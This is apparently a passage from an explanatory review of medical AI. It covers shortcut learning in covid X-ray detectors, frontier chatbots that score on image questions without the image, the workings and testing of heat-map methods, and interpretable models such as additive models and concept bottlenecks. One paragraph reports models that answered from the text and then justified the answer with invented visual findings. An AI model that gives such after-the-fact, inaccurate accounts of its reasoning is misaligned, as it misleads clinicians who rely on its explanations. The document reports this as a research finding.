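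TabPFN-3 cannot correct wrong labels. It averages the diagnoses in its input, so a mistaken diagnosis affects the risks it predicts for similar patients. Because experts disagree about labels, Piffer and colleagues advise developers to find out how a public dataset was labeled before training on it. They also warn that including non-experts in comparisons between software and doctors lowers the human average, which makes the software look better.

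Even a model trained on little data must be tested on real patients. The small network's sensitivity of 81% in Malaysia was measured in 31 people with advanced fibrosis, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 95%. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 246 people with the disease. If one person in twenty in a waiting room has it, a study there would have to recruit nearly 5,000 people to find that many.

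## Tests of opaque models: what they rely on and whether heat maps show it

If the memory clinic's healthy volunteers and patients differ in background noise, that noise is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor reading a short, readable score may notice an odd item, as happened with a pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective. Nobody can read an opaque model this way, so researchers change its input and see how the output changes, or draw a heat map.

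### The covid-19 X-ray detectors

Early in the pandemic, teams had few X-rays of covid patients. They often took these from one collection and X-rays of everybody else from another, so any difference between the collections also predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical detector to find out what it had learned. They trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet, separately on two datasets.

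| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays without covid | 112,120 from one hospital in the United States | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain |
| Covid collection | 408 images from journal figures and websites, most of them covid cases | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region |

DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in the second dataset because all its images came from one region. When they trained the network on one dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out X-rays from that dataset and 0.76 on X-rays from the other. When they swapped the datasets, the AUROCs were 0.995 and 0.70. The network therefore lost about half of its advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second.

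Such a drop can have causes other than shortcuts. The network might have been too flexible, but a logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network had the same gap. The labels might also have meant different things. Journals tend to print clear cases, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have normal-looking lungs. But counting only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of covid did not close the gap.

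The team then drew heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows that journal authors had added, and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. As a second check, the team trained a generative adversarial network to turn X-rays without covid into images resembling covid X-rays. It made the lungs whiter, a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the markers and the brightness of the image borders.

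To confirm that the detector used these features, the team edited X-rays by hand. In one pair of images, pasting the marker from the covid patient's X-ray into that of the patient without covid raised the latter's predicted risk from about one in a million to 50%. The opposite swap lowered the covid patient's predicted risk only from 99.99% to 98.8%, though that cut the odds by more than 99%. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the covid X-rays, multiplied the predicted odds of covid by more than 600. As a control, the team moved 1,000 random patches of the same size for each edit, and at most four had as large an effect.

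These edits to individual images show that the detector used markers and shoulder position, but they do not measure how much of its accuracy depended on them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of covid. They infer this because half of that performance disappeared on new data and shortcuts could have inflated the rest.

### Why held-out patients and more data don't reveal shortcuts

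DeGrave and colleagues never split a patient's X-rays between the training and test sets, so the high internal scores did not come from recognising patients. But the test X-rays came from the same collections as the training X-rays and had the same markers, so internal validation could not expose the shortcut.

Adding patients from the same source reduces overfitting but does not remove the shortcut. Another 100,000 X-rays from the American hospital would carry the same hospital markers, so the network could still rely on them. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcut learning is not limited to covid or to particular types of network, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

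Statistical correction is also difficult when the source and the diagnosis coincide. Some training methods penalise a network for using features that identify the source of an image. In the covid datasets, a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also have to ignore the signs of covid. Developers need images of sick and healthy patients taken on the same machines in the same period.

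Careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, used classifiers designed to detect one image property at a time. Sharpness and contrast separated covid from non-covid X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from BIMCV, the Valencian project that also supplied covid X-rays to DeGrave and colleagues. This does not contradict the findings of DeGrave and colleagues, because they paired those X-rays with another hospital's negative cases, and a dataset without sharpness or contrast shortcuts can still have others.

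External validation detects shortcuts only if they differ between hospitals. In the Valencia data, the beam passed from front to back in 58% of the covid X-rays and 5% of the others. DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks to recognise this view and others to recognise the patient's sex, and the AUROC was at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If a second hospital also used this view more for covid patients, a detector that relied on it would pass external validation there. Similarly, a model for collapsed lungs could learn to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. It would score well at every hospital that uses drains but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

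### Frontier models tested without the image

Chatbots that accept images can use another shortcut by answering from the text of the question. In the preprint *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and JAMA, each with a short case description and at least one image. The models were GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-VL2. The strongest were leading models in 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them. *Nature Medicine* published the work in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*. The table gives the preprint's results for GPT-5.

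| Change to the question | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | NEJM set | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image | JAMA set | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image | 175 that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle the options, no image | Same 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Shuffle the options, with image | Same 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, no image | Same 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
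| Replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, with image | Same 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap in an image that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The first two rows show that a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can read scans. They do not show a fault in the model, because a case description often gives enough information for a diagnosis, and a doctor could also answer some of these questions without the image.

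The 175 questions are stronger evidence, because clinicians had agreed that the answer required the image, and the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?". GPT-5 answered 66 correctly without the image, far too many to be luck, since guessing among five options would give about 35. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, so it must have come from the combination of options. The model may have learned which diagnosis is usually correct in such a list, or memorised the published quiz. Gu and colleagues point out that many of the questions are online, and memorised answers would be a form of data leakage.

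The shuffling test is less convincing. With the options shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly without images and eight more with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on the order of the options, and suggest that the rise could be random variation. The two changes are similar in size, so random variation could explain both.

When Gu and colleagues swapped in an image that made a previously wrong option correct, GPT-5 chose the correct answer about half the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. It therefore used the images, but less reliably than its original score suggested. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

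GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when a scan is missing, but a benchmark that counts refusals as errors ranks GPT-4o below a model that guesses. Gu and colleagues also found models that answered a question correctly without an image and then justified the answer by describing visual findings. These descriptions cannot have been the reason for the answers, even if they sounded sensible.

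*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes similar tests on more recent, mostly smaller models. The researchers removed each chest X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, and recorded how many correct answers each model kept. Without an image, Gemma 4 declined every question about whether a finding was present. For 1,562 of the cat photographs, it replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. Without an image, MedGemma 1.5 kept 42% of its correct answers, Qwen3-VL kept 64%, and Mistral Small 4 kept 86%.

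Mistral Small 4 kept 86% of its correct answers without an image, but nearly all of these were "no", because it answered "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions. More than 80% of its correct answers on real X-rays must therefore also have been "no", compared with 25% to 41% for the models that did use the image, so it probably missed most of the findings that were present. By contrast, a comparison model that used only the image answered "yes" to 84% of the questions when shown the cat, so relying entirely on the image does not ensure that a model will notice when the image isn't an X-ray.

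High accuracy on text questions can also hide a model's poor reading of scans. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 evaluation of ten models on low back pain, found 88.4% accuracy on text questions but poor scores on image-only tasks.

### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

Removing a whole image shows whether a model uses it at all. Heat maps are meant to show which part of the image the model uses, and the three common methods calculate this differently.

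Grad-CAM works inside the network. The last layers of an image network such as DenseNet-121 convert the image into a coarse grid, and at each cell of the grid about a thousand features have some level of activity. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for a finding, such as an enlarged heart, would rise if a feature became slightly more active, and averages this over the grid. The average is the feature's weight. It then multiplies each feature's activity at each cell by the feature's weight, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give the calculation as

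$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{p,q}},\qquad g_{p,q}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kF^k_{p,q}\Big)$$

where $y$ is the score for the finding, $F^k_{p,q}$ is the activity of feature $k$ at cell $(p,q)$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $g$ is the heat map. With only two features, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with activities of 4 and 1 gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 and appears hot. A cell with activities of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which becomes zero. Software then stretches the grid over the image. On a 10 × 10 grid and an image 320 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 pixels, so the map cannot outline a small nodule.

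LIME needs only the model's input and output. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes perhaps 1,000 copies with random patches blacked out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Patches with large positive coefficients appear hot. Because the model was not trained on X-rays with blacked-out patches, its output on these copies may be a poor guide to how it handled the original.

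SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a payment among players who earned it together. Suppose a model at the memory clinic gives a risk of 50% on average and 80% for one patient, who has long pauses and a small vocabulary. If the model knows only about the pauses, its risk is 60%, and if it knows only about the vocabulary, 55%. When the pauses come first, they add 10 points and the vocabulary adds the remaining 20. When the vocabulary comes first, it adds 5 points and the pauses add 25. SHAP averages the two orders, so the pauses get (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and the vocabulary gets (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. Together they make up the full 30 points between the average and this patient. For $m$ measurements the general formula is

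$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, j}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when it knows only the measurements in the set $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those measurements come before measurement $j$.

Two steps in this calculation are approximate. A model can't usually run with measurements missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. This can produce unrealistic combinations, such as an 85-year-old with the voice of a 20-year-old. The number of sets also doubles with each added measurement, so the software has to sample them or use a faster formula. For images, a common version compares the X-ray with several dozen background X-rays and adds up how strongly changing each pixel affects the output. DeGrave and colleagues used this version for their heat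 maps.

### Testing the explanation

Researchers call a heat map faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones that affect the model's output. Localisation, a separate property, means that the map overlaps the area a radiologist would mark.

Akter and colleagues tested whether heat maps point to the tumour and whether they reflect what the model relies on, using 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They trained one network in the ordinary way and a second with an added objective that rewards heat maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The hottest point was inside the tumour in 36% of the second network's maps, compared with 27% of the first's. Of three tests of faithfulness to the model, one favoured the second network, one favoured the first and one was a tie. Both networks identified pituitary tumours with at least 94%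 accuracy, yet the hottest point was inside these tumours less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that the tumour types in this collection can be predicted from other cues, such as which slice of the brain somebody had selected. A map that misses the tumour could therefore accurately reflect a model that relies on such cues.

The usual tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion. Deletion hides the hottest parts of the image first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the hottest parts first, so confidence should rise quickly if the heat map is faithful. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans and found that the result depends heavily on how the software hides a region. When they painted regions black,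 the network's average confidence during deletion was 0.346 with the best method and 0.355 with random order. When they made the network skip the regions instead, it was 0.336 with Grad-CAM and 0.512 with random order. Black paint probably lowered confidence by making the images look strange, regardless of what it covered. The network was correct on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking of the methods may differ for a more accurate network.

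Weight randomisation is a simpler sanity check. Researchers replace some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned, and may just trace the edges in the picture. Some published methods fail this check.

Failing such a test is evidence of a fault, but passing doesn't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a model flags pneumonia if it detects a shadow in either lung, and a patient has shadows in both. Hiding one shadow leaves the output unchanged, so a test that hides one region at a time would rate both as unimportant. Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which area the model used. Heat over the heart could mean the model used the heart's size, brightness or position in the frame, and position could be a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues identified shortcuts by using heat maps to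 form a hypothesis and then editing the images to test it.

### Heat maps at a new hospital

Doctors can't edit every X-ray they read, so a heat map is a useful safeguard only if it helps them notice when a particular output is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026). They used X-rays from the American hospital in the covid study to train a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into small squares and weighs each against all the others. They tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, for up to 12 findings per X-ray. Each model made 303,768 decisions.

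Both models still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. On the findings both sites label, DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on the labels, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The thresholds transferred poorly. DenseNet detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the training hospital but only 0.8% (one case in 121) at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema there was still 0.83.

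The first test of the heat maps measured how well they located findings. For 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside that area 88.8% of the time. The rate varied widely by finding. DenseNet's maps correctly located an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung lining only 5% of the time in Hanoi.

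Radiologists' outlines don't exist for new patients, so the team used a measure that needs no labels. They divided the share of the map's heat that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If 90% of the heat falls on a chest that covers 60% of the image, the value is 1.5. Heat spread evenly gives 1. They calculated an AUROC for how well this value separated correct flags from wrong ones and compared it with the model's confidence, the distance between its score and the threshold.

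| DenseNet-121 | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Flags that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC for separating correct from wrong flags, using confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| The same, using the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding the heat map to an error detector based on confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

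For the transformer, the changes in the last row were between 0 and +0.005. The upper end of every confidence interval, for both models at all three sites, was below 0.011, so a useful gain is very unlikely when developers fit the error detector at the training hospital. A model's own confidence was modestly useful for identifying wrong flags. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet's flags in Hanoi lowered the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest lowered it to 50%.

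The heat map made the Hanoi results worse because its relation to errors had reversed. At the training hospital, after allowing for confidence, DenseNet's flags with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, they were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction. Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings, since the heat maps were close to useless within a single finding at both sites. But a hospital that buys such a detector does not know its mix of errors in advance.

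When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled patients from each hospital, the heat map still did not help it identify wrong flags. It did help identify missed findings at the new hospitals, raising the AUROC by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. They argue that a hospital with labelled patients should first use them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

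Both models passed the weight-randomisation check. After the team reset only the final layer, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 for DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer). The maps therefore depended on what the models had learned, but they still couldn't reveal errors. For DenseNet, this is because the cells of the map, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, add up to the score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map spreads the score over the image, so a wrong high score produces just as much heat as a correct one, and usually in the chest too.

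The measure is coarse because a map centred on the wrong part of the chest scores as well as one centred on the disease. A radiologist might notice the difference, but the team did not test how radiologists read the maps. The result doesn't contradict the covid study, where the maps were useful because the shortcuts lay outside the lungs. In this study, fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had less heat on the chest than an evenly spread map would have.

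### Attention maps in chatbots that read X-rays

Chatbots that read X-rays often come with attention maps, which colour each part of the image by how heavily the network weighted it while producing its answer. Attention is only one step in a long calculation, so a heavily weighted region may have little effect on the answer. In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan's *Attention Without Grounding* audited such maps for three versions of Google's MedGemma, the X-ray model LLaVA-RAD and the general model Qwen3-VL. It tested CheXagent, another X-ray model, differently because CheXagent does not expose its attention.

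They used three tests. The first compared how much the map overlapped a box radiologists had drawn with how much it overlapped boxes in the wrong place. The second measured how much of the map's heat fell inside radiologists' outlines. In the third, they hid each of 256 squares of the X-ray in turn, recorded how much the model's answer changed, and checked whether the squares with the most attention were the ones that changed it most.

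Every chatbot with an attention map failed at least one of the tests. For the basic MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes received less attention (3.7%) than boxes placed at random far away (5.2%). The correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a square was slightly negative for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, between −0.05 and −0.17, so squares with more attention tended to matter slightly less. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding squares had hardly any effect for its attention to match.

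Sadanandan and Behzadan report that Grad-CAM maps for two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests can identify a map that works. Their detailed results are less clear, because they include the outline test for both classifiers and an insertion test for the DenseNet, but not the test that hides squares one at a time. The outline test also does not clearly separate the classifiers from the chatbots, since the DenseNet's maps and the best of MedGemma's both had 21% of their heat inside the outlines. The evidence that attention maps mislead therefore comes mostly from hiding squares, a test with no detailed classifier results for comparison.

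The researchers tested CheXagent by hiding the region that radiologists had marked and comparing the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. Hiding the marked region changed the answer much more on X-rays from Hanoi, but on X-rays from Valencia the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The model apparently relied on the right part of the image only in the Hanoi collection, so a check at one hospital may not hold at another.

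## Comparisons of interpretable models with opaque ones

In the mid-1990s, American researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, according to Verma and Gill (2021). But another program, which learned if-then rules from patient records, produced the strange rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

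The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia matched the records. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that doctors consider them very high risk, treat them aggressively and often admit them to intensive care. This care lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that made their risk look low.

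The neural networks had probably also learned to treat asthma as protective, and nobody could read them to find out what else they had learned. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same pattern, but a person could correct that by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted additive models to pneumonia records. An additive model gives each measurement its own curve, which a doctor can look at. The curves showed the asthma effect again, as well as lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the team had missed the chest pain and heart disease patterns in the 1990s because the rule program had not produced rules about them. The best additive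 model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate here.

The asthma pattern was a real feature of the data, not a result of overfitting. It held for the test patients as well as the training patients, and it would probably hold at any other hospital that treats asthma as an emergency. A model trained on more patients would only have estimated the pattern more precisely. Nested cross-validation and external validation could not have exposed the problem, because the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care and would be wrong only if doctors changed that care.

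### Additive models

An additive model calculates the logarithm of the odds of the disease, or of death, as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the patient's risk, $\beta_0$ is a starting value and $f_j$ is the curve for measurement $j$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The optional last sum contains a few terms for pairs, such as age and cancer, whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A doctor can view each pair as a coloured grid.

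Suppose a 72-year-old with asthma arrives with pneumonia. The curves and numbers below are invented.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.1 |
| Age 72 | +0.5 |
| High urea in the blood | +0.8 |
| Fast breathing | +0.2 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.9 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or 29%. The doctor sees this list, which is the model's own calculation, unlike a list from SHAP. The doctor can also look up the whole curve for age or urea.

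Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how a popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns its curves. The program fits a very small decision tree to one measurement, uses the next measurement to fit another to the remaining error, and cycles through all the measurements many times. The trees for each measurement add up to its curve. The program then looks for useful pairs of measurements, and it averages the curves over models trained on different subsamples of the patients.

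A doctor can edit the model by setting the asthma term to zero. The total becomes −0.6 and the patient's predicted risk rises to 35%. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls this a conservative edit, because it gives asthmatic patients an average risk when their true risk without treatment may be higher. Another remedy, described in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), is to add an input that tracks the better care, such as a recent visit to a lung specialist, and retrain the model. The new input would probably account for the benefit of treatment, so the asthma term would raise the predicted risk.

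The age curve also had an odd jump in risk at 86, possibly because doctors treated the oldest patients less aggressively, and an odd drop for patients over 100. In the 2022 work, an edit to the curve affected 28 patients and would have wrongly classified two of them as high-risk.

Editing a model by setting its asthma term to zero may not remove the whole effect of asthma, because the curves for correlated inputs, such as wheezing, may contain part of it. Researchers also can't use the records to check whether an edit is right, since the records contain only patients who received the usual care. An edited model may even score worse on them. Caruana points out that collecting the correct data would be unethical because it would require withholding treatment from people with asthma.

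### Point scores and nomograms

A point score is an additive model with curves so simple that a doctor can add up the points at the bedside. CURB-65, a widely used score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A confused 70-year-old who meets none of the other criteria scores 2. The doctor can check every step, but the score gives a 66-year-old and a 95-year-old the same point for age.

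A nomogram keeps more detail. It is a printed chart with one ruler per measurement. The doctor finds the patient's value on each ruler, reads off the points, adds them up and finds the risk for that total on a final ruler.

Developers usually fit a nomogram directly to patient records, but Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, derived theirs from trained opaque models. To find the effect of kidney function, for example, they gave every patient the same kidney value, averaged the model's output in log-odds, and repeated this for other values to form a curve. They did the same for pairs of measurements, then used a lasso penalty and the patients' real outcomes to choose which curves to keep and how heavily to weight them. The nomogram leaves out any interactions among three or more measurements in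 the opaque model.

Language models can now write readable models too. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a statistical summary of the training data and had it propose thresholds from medical knowledge. It then wrote a short program of if-then rules or weighted points and revised the program in small steps in response to its errors. They report accuracy comparable to that of the best existing methods, with the clearest advantages in small cohorts and for rare outcomes. The medical knowledge probably explains much of this, since it brings in information from outside the cohort, as pre-training does for TabPFN. But searching through many versions of a program can overfit the patients used to choose among them, even if the chosen program is readable.

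### Prototype networks

The designs above need a table of meaningful measurements, which a scan does not provide. Like any other image network, a prototype network first turns each patch of the scan into a list of numbers. It then compares the patches with a few dozen stored prototypes, which are patches from training images with a known diagnosis. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 in *This Looks Like That*.

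For each prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in the new image and calculates a similarity score from the distance $d$ between the two lists of numbers:

$$s=\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite for a perfect match. The output is a weighted sum of these scores. If a mammogram has a similarity of 3.2 to a spiky cancer with weight 1, and 0.6 to a smooth cyst with weight −0.5, its score for cancer is 3.2 − 0.3 = 2.9. The radiologist sees the two old cases next to the matching parts of the new image, much as a colleague might point to a similar patient.

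The weak point is how the network judges similarity. It measures distance between lists of numbers that it learned itself, so two patches can be close for reasons no radiologist would see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image, which barely changes how it looks, could change which prototypes it matched. A reader can follow the weighted sum, but not how millions of weights produce the similarity scores.

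### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts clinical signs from the scan, then predicts the diagnosis from those signs. In breast ultrasound, the signs might be an irregular shape, a spiky margin and a lump that is taller than it is wide. To train the model, developers need images labelled with every sign as well as the diagnosis.

Suppose the first stage gives these signs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the second stage is a logistic regression with weights 1.5, 2.0 and 1.0 and an intercept of −2.5. The total is −2.5 + 1.35 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% risk of cancer. The radiologist sees the three signs and their probabilities. If she decides that the margin is smooth, she changes the second probability from 0.8 to 0, and the risk falls to 30%. None of the other designs lets a doctor correct the model's reading of a scan in this way.

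A model that first predicts signs and then diagnoses from them explains its diagnosis only if the diagnosis really comes from the signs. Concept leakage occurs when the predicted signs carry other information. Unlike data leakage, it needs no information about the test patients. Suppose the first stage gives a smooth-edged benign lump a 0.04 probability of a spiky margin and a smooth-edged cancer 0.12. A radiologist reads both as "smooth", but the second stage can use the difference to tell them apart. In the usual formal definition, leakage occurs when a predicted sign holds more information about the diagnosis than the true sign does.

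Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how far this can go. They replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and the models still classified more than 85% of everyday photographs correctly in a test with 100 categories. Many recent models calculate both stages with plain weighted sums. If $f(x)$ is the list of numbers for the image, $W_c$ the weights of the first stage and $W_f$ those of the second, then

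$$W_f\,(W_c\,f(x))=(W_fW_c)\,f(x)=W f(x)$$

so the two stages collapse into a single weighted sum, and the names of the concepts make no difference. Tapli and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a nonlinear step to the first stage. Their swap is also a useful check for a medical model. If accuracy survives when nonsense replaces the clinical signs, the signs were not the reason for the diagnosis.

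### Whether concept leakage does harm

Most researchers treat concept leakage as a fault to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models often need it because a list of signs is almost never complete. If the list for breast ultrasound omits an important sign, a model without leakage cannot use that sign and will miss some cancers.

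Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of birds, with the species in place of the diagnosis and only 22 labelled features, such as wing colour. A model restricted to those features identified 48% of the birds. A model that also used 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73%. Both predicted the 22 features with AUROCs of about 0.94. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Two restricted models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5.

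The leaky model needed a special training objective, which measures how well it predicts the species after someone has corrected all the features. Without this objective, correcting the features hardly helped some leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it adds information missing from the list of features while the information about each feature stays in the part a person would correct.

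Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so the comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks. For at least one bird in four, the leaky model was right and the restricted model was wrong. In a medical model, the corresponding cases would be patients whose listed signs probably do not account for the diagnosis.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that correcting one sign can make the prediction worse even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for being benign. The second stage adapts to the first stage's mistakes, and a correction creates a combination of signs and hidden information that did not occur in training.

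They also measured how often this happens. They used the special objective to train models on 80 different sets of 50 bird features, then corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91% of these orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no correction at all. Such points matter because a radiologist with little time would probably correct one or two signs and stop. But the increases were small. The largest increase in each set of orders averaged 0.0054 in log loss, under 1% of the total loss in a similar model. Adding a penalty on harmful steps cut this average to 0.0004 and the share of affected orders to 51%.

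A month later, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) took the question to medical images in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They used three collections of breast ultrasound images, on which specialists had labelled six kinds of sign, including shape, margin and calcifications. They trained models to do well either on average over the possible corrections or after the worst one, and compared the two from the same starting predictions. Worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the benefit by more. In one collection, the harm fell by 0.039 and the benefit by 0.073. A model can show low harm because it hardly reacts to the radiologist's corrections, in which case it also gains little from them.

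The 21 comparisons share patients and models, so they amount to one study. In a separate group of 146 patients, the result was in the same direction, but the interval included zero. The models were also poor at identifying the signs. In one collection, always guessing the most common answer would have beaten them on every kind of sign, although their AUROC for cancer was above 0.7. A radiologist who took the displayed signs as the reasons for the diagnosis would often have been misled.

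Whether leakage does harm therefore depends on what the doctor uses the signs for. Some leakage may be acceptable if she wants an accurate model that she can sometimes correct, provided the developers have tested partial corrections. But any substantial leakage makes the signs unsuitable for checking the reasons for a diagnosis.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found that four types of opaque model had an average AUROC of 0.917 across eight classification datasets, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. Given 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the additive model would rank about 17 more pairs in the wrong order than the opaque models would.

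Only three of the eight datasets are clinical: 699 breast tumour samples, 768 people tested for diabetes and 270 people examined for heart disease. The others concern speech sounds, the breakdown of chemicals, spam email and the quality of red and white wine. Selbæk and Hammer don't report results for each dataset separately, so the whole gap could come from the spam and wine data. Their additive model also had no terms for pairs of features, and including them might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, 0.917 is an average over four opaque models, and the best of them on each dataset probably did better.

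The medical comparisons show smaller differences or none.

| AUROC | Logistic or linear model | Additive models | Opaque models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, Caruana and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.846–0.849 |
| Heart disease, benchmark quoted by Liyanage and Thayasivam | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851–0.890 |
| Death after a heart transplant, Pigot and colleagues | 0.620 | 0.615–0.647 | 0.642–0.646 |
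| Eight mixed datasets, Selbæk and Hammer | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 (average) |

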